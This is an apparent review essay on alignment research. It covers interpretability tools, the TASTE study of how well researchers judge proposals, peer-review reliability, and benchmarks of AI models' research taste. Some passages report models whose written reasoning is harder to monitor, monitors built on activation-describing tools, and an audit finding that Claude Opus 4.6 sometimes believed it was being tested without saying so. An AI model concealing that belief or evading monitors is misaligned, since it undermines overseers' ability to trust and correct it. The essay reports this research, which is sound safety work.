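Reducing loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes a great deal of training. DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study implies that the part of the loss above a floor of about 1.69 shrinks in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.154. Here the loss has risen from 2.0 to 2.2, so that part has grown from 0.31 to 0.51, and the model performs as if its developer had trained it with about 25 times less computing power. For the best autoencoders of the time, Bushnaq estimated that the increase in loss was usually equivalent to reducing training compute by a factor of more than ten or a hundred.

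Gao agreed that the percentage was misleading and proposed also scoring how well people could explain when each entry becomes active. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that researchers didn't know how to evaluate these tools.

### Testing the tool on a job

One remedy is to test the tool against a simpler method on a practical task. Nanda's team did this for sparse autoencoders in a 2025 post on "negative results". The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts missing from the training data. The simpler method was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw activations and learns the weights from labelled examples.

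The linear probe outperformed the autoencoders, though training them on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team moved most of its effort elsewhere but kept the autoencoder as one tool among several.

This was a fair test of one use, though it favoured the probe because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An auditor may suspect that something is wrong with a model without knowing what, and then has no labels to train a probe on. An autoencoder might still suggest where to look, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) still called it a valuable tool. The result is more damaging to the old scores than to autoencoders themselves, since years of better reconstruction had not produced a tool that could beat the probe, a weighted sum, at this job.

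### Two teams change course

Google DeepMind announced its "pragmatic" programme in December 2025. The team behind it has adopted proxy tasks and now picks problems that suit its strengths, even if solving them involves no reverse-engineering. It had found that interpretability researchers' skills and tastes carried over well to important, neglected problems outside their usual area, and it urged more researchers in industry and universities to choose problems the same way.

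Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had aimed to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts work together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers would understand AI systems before the systems became overwhelmingly powerful. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now prioritizes research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

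One reason is that reading what models write has become a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another of the team's reasons is that investigators of the recent incidents wanted to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its transcript may not reveal.

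The team has also found a method that seems to work better than fully explaining the mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training again rewards accurate rebuilding and does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

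This time the researchers also tested whether the tool helped AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, and agents with the tool did better than those without it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, although Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

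### Correction or retreat?

On a favourable reading, both teams fixed a poorly formulated problem. "Understand the network" has no agreed test of success, so researchers adopted a score they could compute, and many of them improved at a task nobody needed done. In Kimball's terms, they gave the right answer to the wrong problem. A team that has to catch a misaligned model will find out much sooner if its tool is useless.

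The unfavourable reading is that the field has drifted from its original purpose. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that an influential early paper expressed the hope that reverse-engineering would help people anticipate safety problems in powerful models that nobody had built yet. A monitor can be useful within 18 months without helping anyone anticipate such problems, and it gives its makers the quick, visible results that kept Bob going. If Soares is right about the sharp left turn, a tool that has only worked on present models could fail when people need it most.

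Wentworth largely exempted interpretability from his criticism. In the comments, he said that much of the work was poor but the field's incentives didn't seem too badly skewed. He thought it was plausibly on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected it to have. Someone who accepts that estimate could defend the shift away from interpretability because the work wouldn't finish in time. They could also regret it, because alignment research would be giving up one of the few approaches he thought might handle those problems.

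Researchers may also have given up on full understanding because of a false assumption. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (November 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong diagnosis. He had helped find some of the original evidence for superposition, which he now thinks he misread. An early image model had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them were easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model, about 90% of the units had one main function. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found that only 1.7% of neurons in an older model were interpretable.

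The two percentages come from different models, tools and criteria, and Cammarata warns against relying on a single number. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds that most neuron activity is dispensable. According to testingthewaters's summary, removing the weakest 92% of activations in one type of model raised the loss by only 2.9%. Bushnaq's complaint applies here too, because if the loss was 2.0, that increase would be equivalent under the Chinchilla formula to training with about a third of the computing power. Descriptions that hold on ordinary text may also fail in the unexpected situations that worried the field's founders. Still, if most neurons are readable, many researchers spent years building tools to untangle something that was not very tangled, and the ambitious goal may be closer than it looked when the two teams changed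 course.

Each reading seems right about a different decision. Google DeepMind corrected a mistake when it stopped trying to improve its reconstruction score, because it had direct evidence that better reconstruction wasn't producing a better detector. Anthropic partly retreated from the problem of future models when it shortened its horizon, though the team still studies how models think and generalise. The shorter horizon may also be the right choice while current models are attacking real systems.

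How much harm the shift toward easier problems does depends on whether tools built for today's models keep working on later ones. Anthropic could test this by giving a series of increasingly capable models the same hidden aim and using the same method to look for it in each. If detection gets steadily worse, the team's work on today's models would be teaching it how to monitor models that will soon be obsolete.

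## Can anyone tell a good research question before the work is done?

Anyone who says that alignment researchers work on the wrong problems assumes that a careful person can recognise better ones in advance, but the evidence for this is thin. When experienced safety researchers judge proposals independently, they agree barely more often than they would by chance. They agree more when they feel sure and have discussed the proposals, but nobody has checked whether the proposals they prefer turn out better.

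### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

The most direct test is TASTE, which Baig and colleagues released in August 2026. They started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for a four-month fellowship. For each proposal, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a question that might have prompted it. In one, a developer's defences against prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads) do well on benchmarks but let new kinds of attack through after release, and the developer asks what research would help.

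Opus 4.6 then wrote 80 new proposals for each of the 45 questions, and several rounds of filtering cut these to three per question, or 135 in total.

Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). They gave a 5 about 2% of the time. Four researchers judged each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner, and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

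Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not heard the discussion. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
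| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not bring the researchers closer together overall. It helped only with the judgements they felt strongly about, perhaps because talking to a partner showed them which of their opinions they could defend. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores gave 57%, so the discussion itself seems to have helped. But the 68% is based on only 58 comparisons, and a second group of researchers could easily produce a figure ten points higher or lower.

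The proposals may also have been unusually hard to tell apart, because each had already been chosen over dozens of others. Researchers would presumably agree more about a set that included the rejected ones.

### Why they disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different empirical expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise | 23% |
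| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More careful reading, clearer writing and a literature search might remove the four causes from misreading to unclear instructions, which together account for 37% of the disagreements. Different expectations are harder to remove, but an experiment can often show which one is right, and a small pilot study may be enough.

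No experiment can settle how much novelty should count in judging a proposal. In one discussion, two researchers considered a proposal to test whether jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, leave detectable traces. One liked it as a simple first step that other work could build on. The other thought it only did what the question required, and preferred a rival proposal with a less obvious idea. They understood each other but still ranked the two proposals differently.

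### What the filter removes

Labels that other experts reject half the time would make a poor answer key for a benchmark, so Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They compared proposals written for different questions as well as for the same one, and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals.

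Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time. For many pairs no second researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. A more common measure, which they mention in their summary, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs. When they dropped the four proposals that appeared most often, the estimate fell to 70%. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. The evidence that the filters work comes from the same ratings as the 77%, so new raters might well agree less.

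The filters make the benchmark more reliable by discarding most of the contested cases. They remove cases like the dispute about jailbreak traces, where one researcher gave both proposals a 3 after the discussion and the other scored the rival proposal only slightly higher. SoundnessBench also excludes contested papers. A funder rarely needs help with a pair that one expert scores 4 and 2, and would benefit more from help choosing between projects that sensible people rank differently. TASTE provides little evidence about those choices.

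### Agreement without correctness

Even unanimous experts can be wrong. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that every researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Researchers who agree 53% of the time, only slightly more often than chance, could still each be right 62% of the time (p = 0.62). A majority vote of five such researchers would then be right about 72% of the time. At 77% agreement, p is 0.87.

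But each equation has a second solution. Agreement of 77% also fits p = 0.13, because people who are usually wrong agree as often as people who are usually right. The calculation also assumes that people's mistakes are independent. The ten researchers came from MATS and Constellation, two organisations in the same small field, and had probably read many of the same papers. If they all favoured the same fashionable kind of project, they could agree every time and be right half the time.

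The study can't separate these possibilities because nobody carried out the 135 proposals. It measures whether researchers share a taste, which is useful to know before training a model to imitate it, but it doesn't show whether that taste is good.

### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the same pairs, along with the instructions the researchers had received. The best, Claude Fable 5, chose the labelled proposal 60% of the time. The others scored between 41% and 59%, and the average for all 19 was 52%.

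These results are very close to what guessing would produce. On 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 5 points, and the 19 models' scores have about the same spread. The best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. Small changes in wording also changed the models' ranking. In the main version, the models predicted how a particular researcher had scored each proposal. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinion instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% and Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%.

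Two results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and it scored 62% on the pairs that included none of the four most common proposals. But the rise amounts to about 11 pairs, so it is weak evidence at best.

Newer models did not reliably score higher than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, scored 56%, while Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%. General ability evidently doesn't lead to a high score on this test. But a low score is hard to interpret, because a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

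Some of the models' errors came from judging proposals by how directly they answered the question, although both researchers and models had been told to judge each proposal on its merits instead. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each proposal answered it, compared with 5% when the proposals answered different questions. Fable 5 got 69% of the pairs with different questions right but only 31% of those with a shared question.

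Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on the shared-question pairs by an average of 17 percentage points. There are only 18 such pairs, and Fable 5 still got just 47% of them right. Even so, anyone asking a model to compare project ideas could easily try leaving out the request that produced them. It would also be wise to ask again with the order reversed, since swapping the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points.

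Models also chose proposals on different grounds from the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' importance ratings correlated strongly with their own choices (.56 to .83) but only weakly with the researchers' choices (.07 to .23). Their novelty ratings predicted the researchers' choices fairly well (.36 to .51), but novelty carried almost no weight in the models' own choices.

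So the models could often identify the quality that the researchers rewarded, but didn't reward it themselves. It isn't clear that they should have, because researchers who have read hundreds of proposals may overvalue a fresh one, and an unoriginal project can be what a safety team most needs. Both groups also tended to choose the project that the models had rated less tractable, so the researchers showed no bias toward easy work, at least in this setting.

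### Ten minutes each

Some readers objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, then an hour to discuss them, which is six minutes of reading and four of discussion per proposal for projects that would take two fellows four months. The models couldn't look up earlier work or discuss the proposals with a partner. A fairer summary is therefore that the models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals in pairs.

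The objection is a good one. More time would probably help with the misreadings and the missed literature, but it would do less to resolve disagreements about what matters. Extra reasoning produced a clear gain only for Fable 5, so a longer time limit might not have changed the other models' results much.

A small trial under more realistic conditions was no more encouraging. In December 2025 Baig and colleagues used a language model to write 40 proposals, chose their two favourites and entered them in the real selection round for the fellowship. They did not tell the selectors that a model had written them, and nobody noticed. One proposal ranked 37th out of 74, and the other came last, although three safety researchers had picked it as among the best of the 40. Two proposals are too few to prove much, but the result fits the low agreement in the main study.

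### Ideas before and after the work

To compare judgements of research ideas with outcomes, somebody has to carry out the ideas, which takes a lot of work. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto made this comparison in two studies of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), 49 researchers each wrote an idea on one of seven topics, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style so that reviewers couldn't easily recognise the source. Seventy-nine researchers then rated the ideas from 1 to 10. For novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The model's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility.

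The human writers may not have offered their best work. Most came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it at about the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers also didn't agree much with each other. Si and colleagues tested whether one group of reviewers could tell apart the ideas that another group had rated highest and lowest. The two groups agreed 56% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%.

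The second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out. People had written 19 of the ideas and the model had written 24. Each researcher spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper. New reviewers then scored the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

Scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures, although 43 projects are too few to show that the human ideas were better.

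Running an experiment can't make an idea less original, even if it shows that the idea doesn't work. So unless the researchers changed the ideas substantially while carrying them out, the fall in novelty scores means that the first reviewers overrated the originality of the model's proposals. They may have done so because an unfamiliar combination of techniques looks more original before anyone has to spell out the details.

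This is the best evidence available that judging proposals can favour the wrong ones, because random assignment prevented the keenest researchers from choosing the ideas they liked. But it measures outcomes by reviewers' opinions of a short paper, and a weak result may reflect a poor match between the idea and the person assigned to it. The size of the drop may not hold for current models, since the ideas came from a 2024 system, but the warning about reviewers doesn't depend on which model wrote the ideas.

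### Reviewers and grant panels

Scientists disagree about finished papers too. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 23% of them, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Even though the reviewers could see the results, they did better than chance by only a modest margin.

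Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who had run a similar experiment at the 2014 conference, later compared its reviewers' scores with the papers' citation counts. Higher scores didn't predict more citations among accepted papers, but they did to some extent among rejected papers that were published elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If the same is true of research proposals, a mentor's rejection of an idea deserves more weight than their enthusiasm for one.

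Grant reviewers judge work that hasn't been done yet, which is closer to choosing a question. In a 2018 study led by Elizabeth Pier, 43 reviewers assessed 25 applications to the NIH. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the study couldn't show whether reviewers agree about hopeless applications.

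Reviewers show some skill in larger samples. Danielle Li and Leila Agha examined more than 130,000 grants that the same agency had funded between 1980 and 2008. After they adjusted for applicants' track records and institutions, a panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. The two findings are compatible because a panel combines several opinions, and a weak signal that is undetectable in 25 applications can be clear in 130,000. A signal that weak is little help to someone choosing a single project.

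Any study that grades research questions has to cope with this kind of disagreement, including the comparison of AI and human ideas in political science that Hall and Myers (2026) describe in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*

### Citation speed as an answer key

Researchers can avoid relying on reviewers by treating what happened after publication as the right answer. For *TastyBench*, posted in 2025, Parv Mahajan and two co-authors used how quickly a paper gathered citations. They searched for papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, kept those with at least 20 citations, and removed any that did not propose a new training algorithm for maths, coding or reasoning. For each of the remaining 38, they fitted a straight line to its citations over the first 15 months, then ranked the papers by slope.

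A language model then reduced each abstract to its core idea, leaving out the results, and other models chose which of two ideas a researcher should pursue. Mahajan and colleagues combined the choices into a ranking and compared it with the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally ineffective. Telling them that only citation speed mattered didn't help, and neither did giving them longer summaries of the methods. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given the full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results, its ranking had a correlation of .525 with the real one.

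Mahajan and colleagues conclude that these models don't have superhuman taste, but decline to say that the models are worse than people, because no people took the test. They also doubt their measure, citation speed, because it may reflect how much computing power the experiments used or how famous the authors were. Every paper in the set had also succeeded well enough to be published.

The lack of failed projects is probably the most serious of these faults. When a researcher chooses a project, the main danger is usually that it won't work at all, and a test built from 38 successful papers can't measure whether anyone would have predicted that. Ideas that many people can use immediately also score well on citation speed, even if they matter little.

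Zhong and colleagues use another outcome, the work that a research community published the following year. This reduces the influence of fame, but it rewards a model for predicting what other researchers will work on. A model that proposed an important problem everyone else had neglected would score badly.

### A taste test for applicants

MATS, the training programme from which some of the TASTE raters came, tried to measure research taste in people. Applicants for its summer 2026 cohort could take a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction, and 393 of those applying to do experimental research took it. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, an unsigned analysis of the programme's admissions data, compares their scores with whether mentors later listed them in their rankings of candidates.

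The analysis reports an AUC of 0.634, which means that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher test score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time. A general score for research experience, technical skill and soft skills had an AUC of 0.624 on the same people. Given a margin of error of about 0.06 on each figure, the two scores did about equally well.

| Result on the taste test | Applicants | Ranked by a mentor |
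|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The comparison somewhat favors the taste test. MATS had already used the general score to decide who reached this stage, which removed many low scorers and left less variation in that score from which to predict mentors' rankings. Mentors may also have seen the taste results before they ranked anyone, in which case part of the test's apparent predictive power comes from its influence on their rankings.

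The two scores were almost uncorrelated (r = .03), so they seem to measure different things and would work better together. If both follow bell curves and are independent, combining them would raise the AUC to about 0.68. That would be useful for deciding whom to interview but is far too low for deciding whom to admit.

The applicants flagged for misusing AI scored 64.2 on average, and those who exceeded expectations scored 64.4. Either the flagged applicants were strong candidates anyway, or a language model can produce the kind of answer the graders rewarded. If a model can produce such answers, a high score on a take-home version would be little evidence of the applicant's own taste.

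The bigger limitation is that mentors also judge applicants before the work is done. Their rankings show whom they wanted, and they may have wanted people who think as they do. MATS could learn more by waiting until the cohort's projects are finished, then asking researchers who don't know the test scores to rate how much each project mattered. Only admitted applicants would have a project to rate, so MATS would need to admit some people with low taste scores to find out whether the test was right about them.

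## Do AI research assistants choose good questions?

The best AI research assistants of late 2026 can design experiments for a stated problem at least as well as human experts. The evidence that they choose good problems is much weaker. Five studies from 2026 gave models different amounts of choice, from a fixed problem with a fixed score to almost complete freedom, and the models did best where they had the least choice.

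### Choosing only the experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and human experts the same eight problems in AI development, such as selecting training data, each with a score to improve. The model under test described an experiment in words instead of writing code, and a separate coding agent ran it on a single chip and reported the result. Everybody used the same coding agent. This continued until the experiments had used 40 hours of computing time or five days had passed.

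The 24 experts had the same limits and coding agent, but weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 was the best model, with a multiplier of 2.3, meaning it needed about 43% of the experts' computing time. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, or from 87% down to 23% of the experts' time. The interval is wide because there are only eight problems and results vary greatly between them. If anything, the comparison favors the experts, since it sets their best attempt against the average of the model's six. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and an expert's cost $9,123.

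Most of the recent progress has been in speed. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Regardless of computing time, their final scores relative to those of the experts have doubled only about every 15 months, with no acceleration.

The experts also accounted for random variation better. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied when they repeated the same run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run. An AI judge compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature and found that all of them tuned, combined or modified known methods. All of the experts' submissions did too, so problems of this kind may not require a new method.

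One variation comes closer to testing how models formulate a problem. For four of the eight problems, Jaffe and Sherburn told the model that a hidden score existed but not how they calculated it, so the model had to decide what counted as progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Opus 4.5. Both models sensibly built their own tests, but Opus 4.5 mostly took its test data from its training data, and these tests often predicted the hidden score poorly. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never tried this version, so their performance might have dropped just as much.

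When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a published model of AI progress, the forecast chance that better taste alone would keep AI research accelerating rose from 51% to 88%. The calculation assumes that models improve at choosing problems, which TasteVal didn't test, as fast as they improve at designing experiments.

### Choosing between two directions

In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) asked models to choose a project's next step from only two options. They summarised the goals and results of 19 machine learning papers. One option was a next step that the paper's authors had recommended, and the other came from the "future work" of a similar paper. Eight models answered 80 such questions twice, once with the options in each order.

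The eight models picked the authors' direction both times in 45% to 67.5% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They picked the other direction both times in 15% to 36% of cases, and in the rest their answer changed with the order of the two directions.

Ten people who tried 23 of the questions chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. They saw each question in only one order, which makes them look more consistent than the models. Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed most with the authors, chose their direction in both orders for 67.5% of questions and in one order for another 17.5%, so about 76% of its answers matched theirs (67.5 + 17.5 ÷ 2). The people answered a small and different selection of questions, so these figures don't show that Gemini did better.

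Agreeing with the authors isn't much evidence of judgement. A crude rule that picks whichever option is closer in meaning to the project summary, as measured by a standard text-comparison tool, would agree with them 80% of the time. No model agreed with them that often in both orders of the options.

Researchers may also be wrong about what their project should do next. One project built a team of AI agents for scientific work that passed requests to the right agent 90% of the time. Its researchers wanted to connect the system more closely to scientific computing facilities. Claude Opus 4.5 chose reliability on long tasks as the first priority, because at 90% accuracy, ten requests in a row would all reach the right agent only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). This argument is reasonable, and nobody has tried both directions to see which is better. Trehan and Chopra therefore treat the researchers'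 choice as a point of comparison, not the right answer.

The models' disagreements with the authors were systematic. On 24 of the 80 questions, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' direction, and most of these rejections persisted when the prompt was reworded. Models often preferred testing whether a result held at a larger scale or in new settings to putting it to use. But the study doesn't adjust for how often each kind of option appeared, so this preference may partly reflect which pairs the models saw.

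### Proposing five small experiments

In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six models to propose novel and meaningful research and let them choose the questions. Each model read seven papers on language processing from August and September 2026. For each paper, it proposed five small experiments working alone and five more as a team of copies, with two proposers, a critic and a lead. One model refused to work alone on one paper, which left 415 proposals.

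Before the experiments ran, the model named a numerical result that would support its hypothesis, estimated how likely that result was, and ranked its five proposals. A separate AI agent then tried to carry out every proposal, with at most 45 minutes on a single machine. AI auditors judged whether each experiment was sound and valuable, and two AI judges searched for earlier work that had done the same experiment. After the study, AI reviewers judged how each experiment related to the paper and estimated how many of ten researchers would have thought of it.

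Of the 415 proposals, 194 were sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the paper in a way the reviewers thought few or no researchers would have listed. Of the 412 experiments that ran, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims, and about 5% opened a new direction. The format probably lowers the last figure, since a 45-minute follow-up to somebody else's paper is unlikely to start a new line of research.

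| Model | Proposals | Sound, valuable and new | Beyond the paper and non-obvious |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70 | 47 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 42 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 70 | 41 | 42 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 37 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 70 | 19 | 13 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 70 | 8 | 12 |

The last two columns are separate judgements, so a proposal can count in both. Opus 5.5 used computing time more efficiently than any other model in TasteVal, but it rarely proposed a non-obvious question here. GPT-6 Astra did so four times as often. A model that is good at experiments on a fixed problem may therefore not ask unexpected questions. But unexpected questions aren't always better. The reviewers recommended a larger study more often for the proposals of Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 than for those of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

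The models were worse at choosing among their own ideas than at producing them. A model's top choice was the auditors' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Taking the experiment the model had written first did about as well, with the top choice ahead by 3 percentage points (95% interval from −8 to 15).

The order of writing explains much of this. Models tended to write their most obvious idea first. The first idea appeared on a list of obvious follow-ups 61% of the time, compared with 35% for the fifth, and models ranked it first in 47% of cases. Their top-ranked experiments also produced the result they had named more often than their bottom-ranked ones (47% against 29%). Even the 38% may overstate the models' judgement, because the auditors also ranked obvious follow-ups higher, and a shared preference for safe experiments would look like good judgement.

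All the judges in Kanke's study were AI models, and two of the three auditors were also contestants. When tested on ten experiments with deliberate faults, the auditors caught eight, and they raised no false alarms on the originals. This is reassuring about their ability to judge whether an experiment is sound, but it is little evidence that they can recognise a valuable question. The study had no human baseline, so researchers given the same papers and limits might also have produced mostly obvious follow-ups.

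### Choosing the question too

Hall and Myers set a broader task in a field where experiments are rare. In their test, SnyderBench, models propose a question about cause and effect in American politics and a way to answer it. The human standard is Jim Snyder, a leading political economist and Hall's former doctoral adviser. Nineteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples and then made 15 attempts each, producing more than 260 usable proposals.

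AI models and doctoral candidates in American politics compared a proposal by a model with one condensed from a highly cited paper by Snyder, without knowing which was which. They first chose the design that would answer its own question more convincingly, then the proposal that would teach them more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answer yet.

The models have overtaken Snyder on design. GPT-4's designs won only 9% of comparisons with Snyder's, and almost every model released before 2026 lost more often than it won. Almost all the models released since January 2026 won more often than they lost. The early models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which can't separate the effect of the policy from other differences between the states. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who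 is affected. However, the graders still rated the questions in most models' proposals as substantially less valuable than Snyder's.

The human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were better, but graders who agree barely more often than chance can still share a real preference. If each grader independently preferred Snyder's question 60% of the time, two graders would agree only 52% of the time, but Snyder would have a clear lead over hundreds of comparisons. Each grader's standards may also change over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measured this by having the same participants rate one research idea on two occasions.

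Hall and Myers wonder whether people value a political science question partly because a human came up with it. Since the graders didn't know who had written what, such a preference could have affected the result only if they recognised the models' style. A simpler explanation is selection, since Snyder's highly cited papers are the successes of a long career, whereas the models' proposals were whatever they produced in 15 attempts. Comparing the models' proposals with Snyder's least-cited papers, or with ideas he abandoned, would show how much of the gap comes from selection.

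For IdeaTaste, Zhong and colleagues judged models' research proposals against the work of a whole research community. Six models wrote proposals in four areas of AI research, usually 300 at a time. An AI judge then compared each human paper from 2026 with the five most similar proposals and checked whether any of them shared the paper's problem, motivation, approach, research plan or type of contribution. Rarer matches counted for more.

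Zhong and colleagues found that even the human papers from 2026 scored only 11% to 14% on this scale when compared with one another. The models averaged 18% of that human level, so a typical set of proposals scored around 2%. Part of the gap arises because someone writing in August 2026 could respond to a paper from March, while the models could not. There were also many more human papers than proposals, but raising the number of proposals up to 17-fold to match the number of papers left the score well below the human level.

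### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hall and Myers conclude that models design studies well but mostly ask weaker questions. Zhong and colleagues conclude almost the reverse, that models can find the directions a community works on but not the concrete approaches it takes. The studies differ in field, models and measure, any of which could explain the disagreement.

| | Hall and Myers | Zhong and colleagues |
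|---|---|---|
| Field | American politics | Four areas of AI research |
| Models | 19, including some of the strongest available | Six, mostly small or cheap |
| Human standard | Highly cited papers by one scholar | Papers a community published in 2026 |
| A question scores well if | Graders think its answer would teach more | A 2026 paper asks it too |
| A method scores well if | Graders find it more convincing | A 2026 paper uses it too |

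The results of SnyderBench and IdeaTaste probably conflict mostly because the two score proposals differently. SnyderBench gives a model credit for a sound method that nobody has published, while IdeaTaste's matching score does not. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples concerns language models divided into many sub-networks, which run slowly when they have to fetch sub-networks from outside fast memory. A 2026 paper retrained the part that chooses between sub-networks so that it would reuse recent ones. An AI proposed leaving the model unchanged and predicting which sub-networks it would need next, so that the system could fetch them early. The judge correctly marked the approaches as different, but the AI's proposal might still have worked.

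Higher matching scores also went with lower quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of the six models, but reviewers who didn't know the source gave its proposals an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was among the worst at matching but received the highest rating of the six, 47, close to the human papers' 49. A model can apparently match many papers by writing vague or conventional proposals, and it may write a good proposal that matches none of them.

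But the blind reviews, which resemble Hall and Myers's method, also found the AI proposals weaker in execution. Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents, half of them written by models, with these average scores out of 100:

| | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 63 | 58 |
| Contribution | 54 | 45 |
| Soundness | 50 | 39 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 |

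The choice of models could account for much of this. In SnyderBench, models released before 2026 usually lost on design too, and two of the six models in IdeaTaste date from 2025. The other four are newer but far from the strongest available. Kanke found a similar divide. About three in five proposals from the four larger models were sound, valuable and new, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. The reviews may not have been truly blind either. Reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, compared with 39% of the human papers, so prejudice against AI writing could have lowered the scores.

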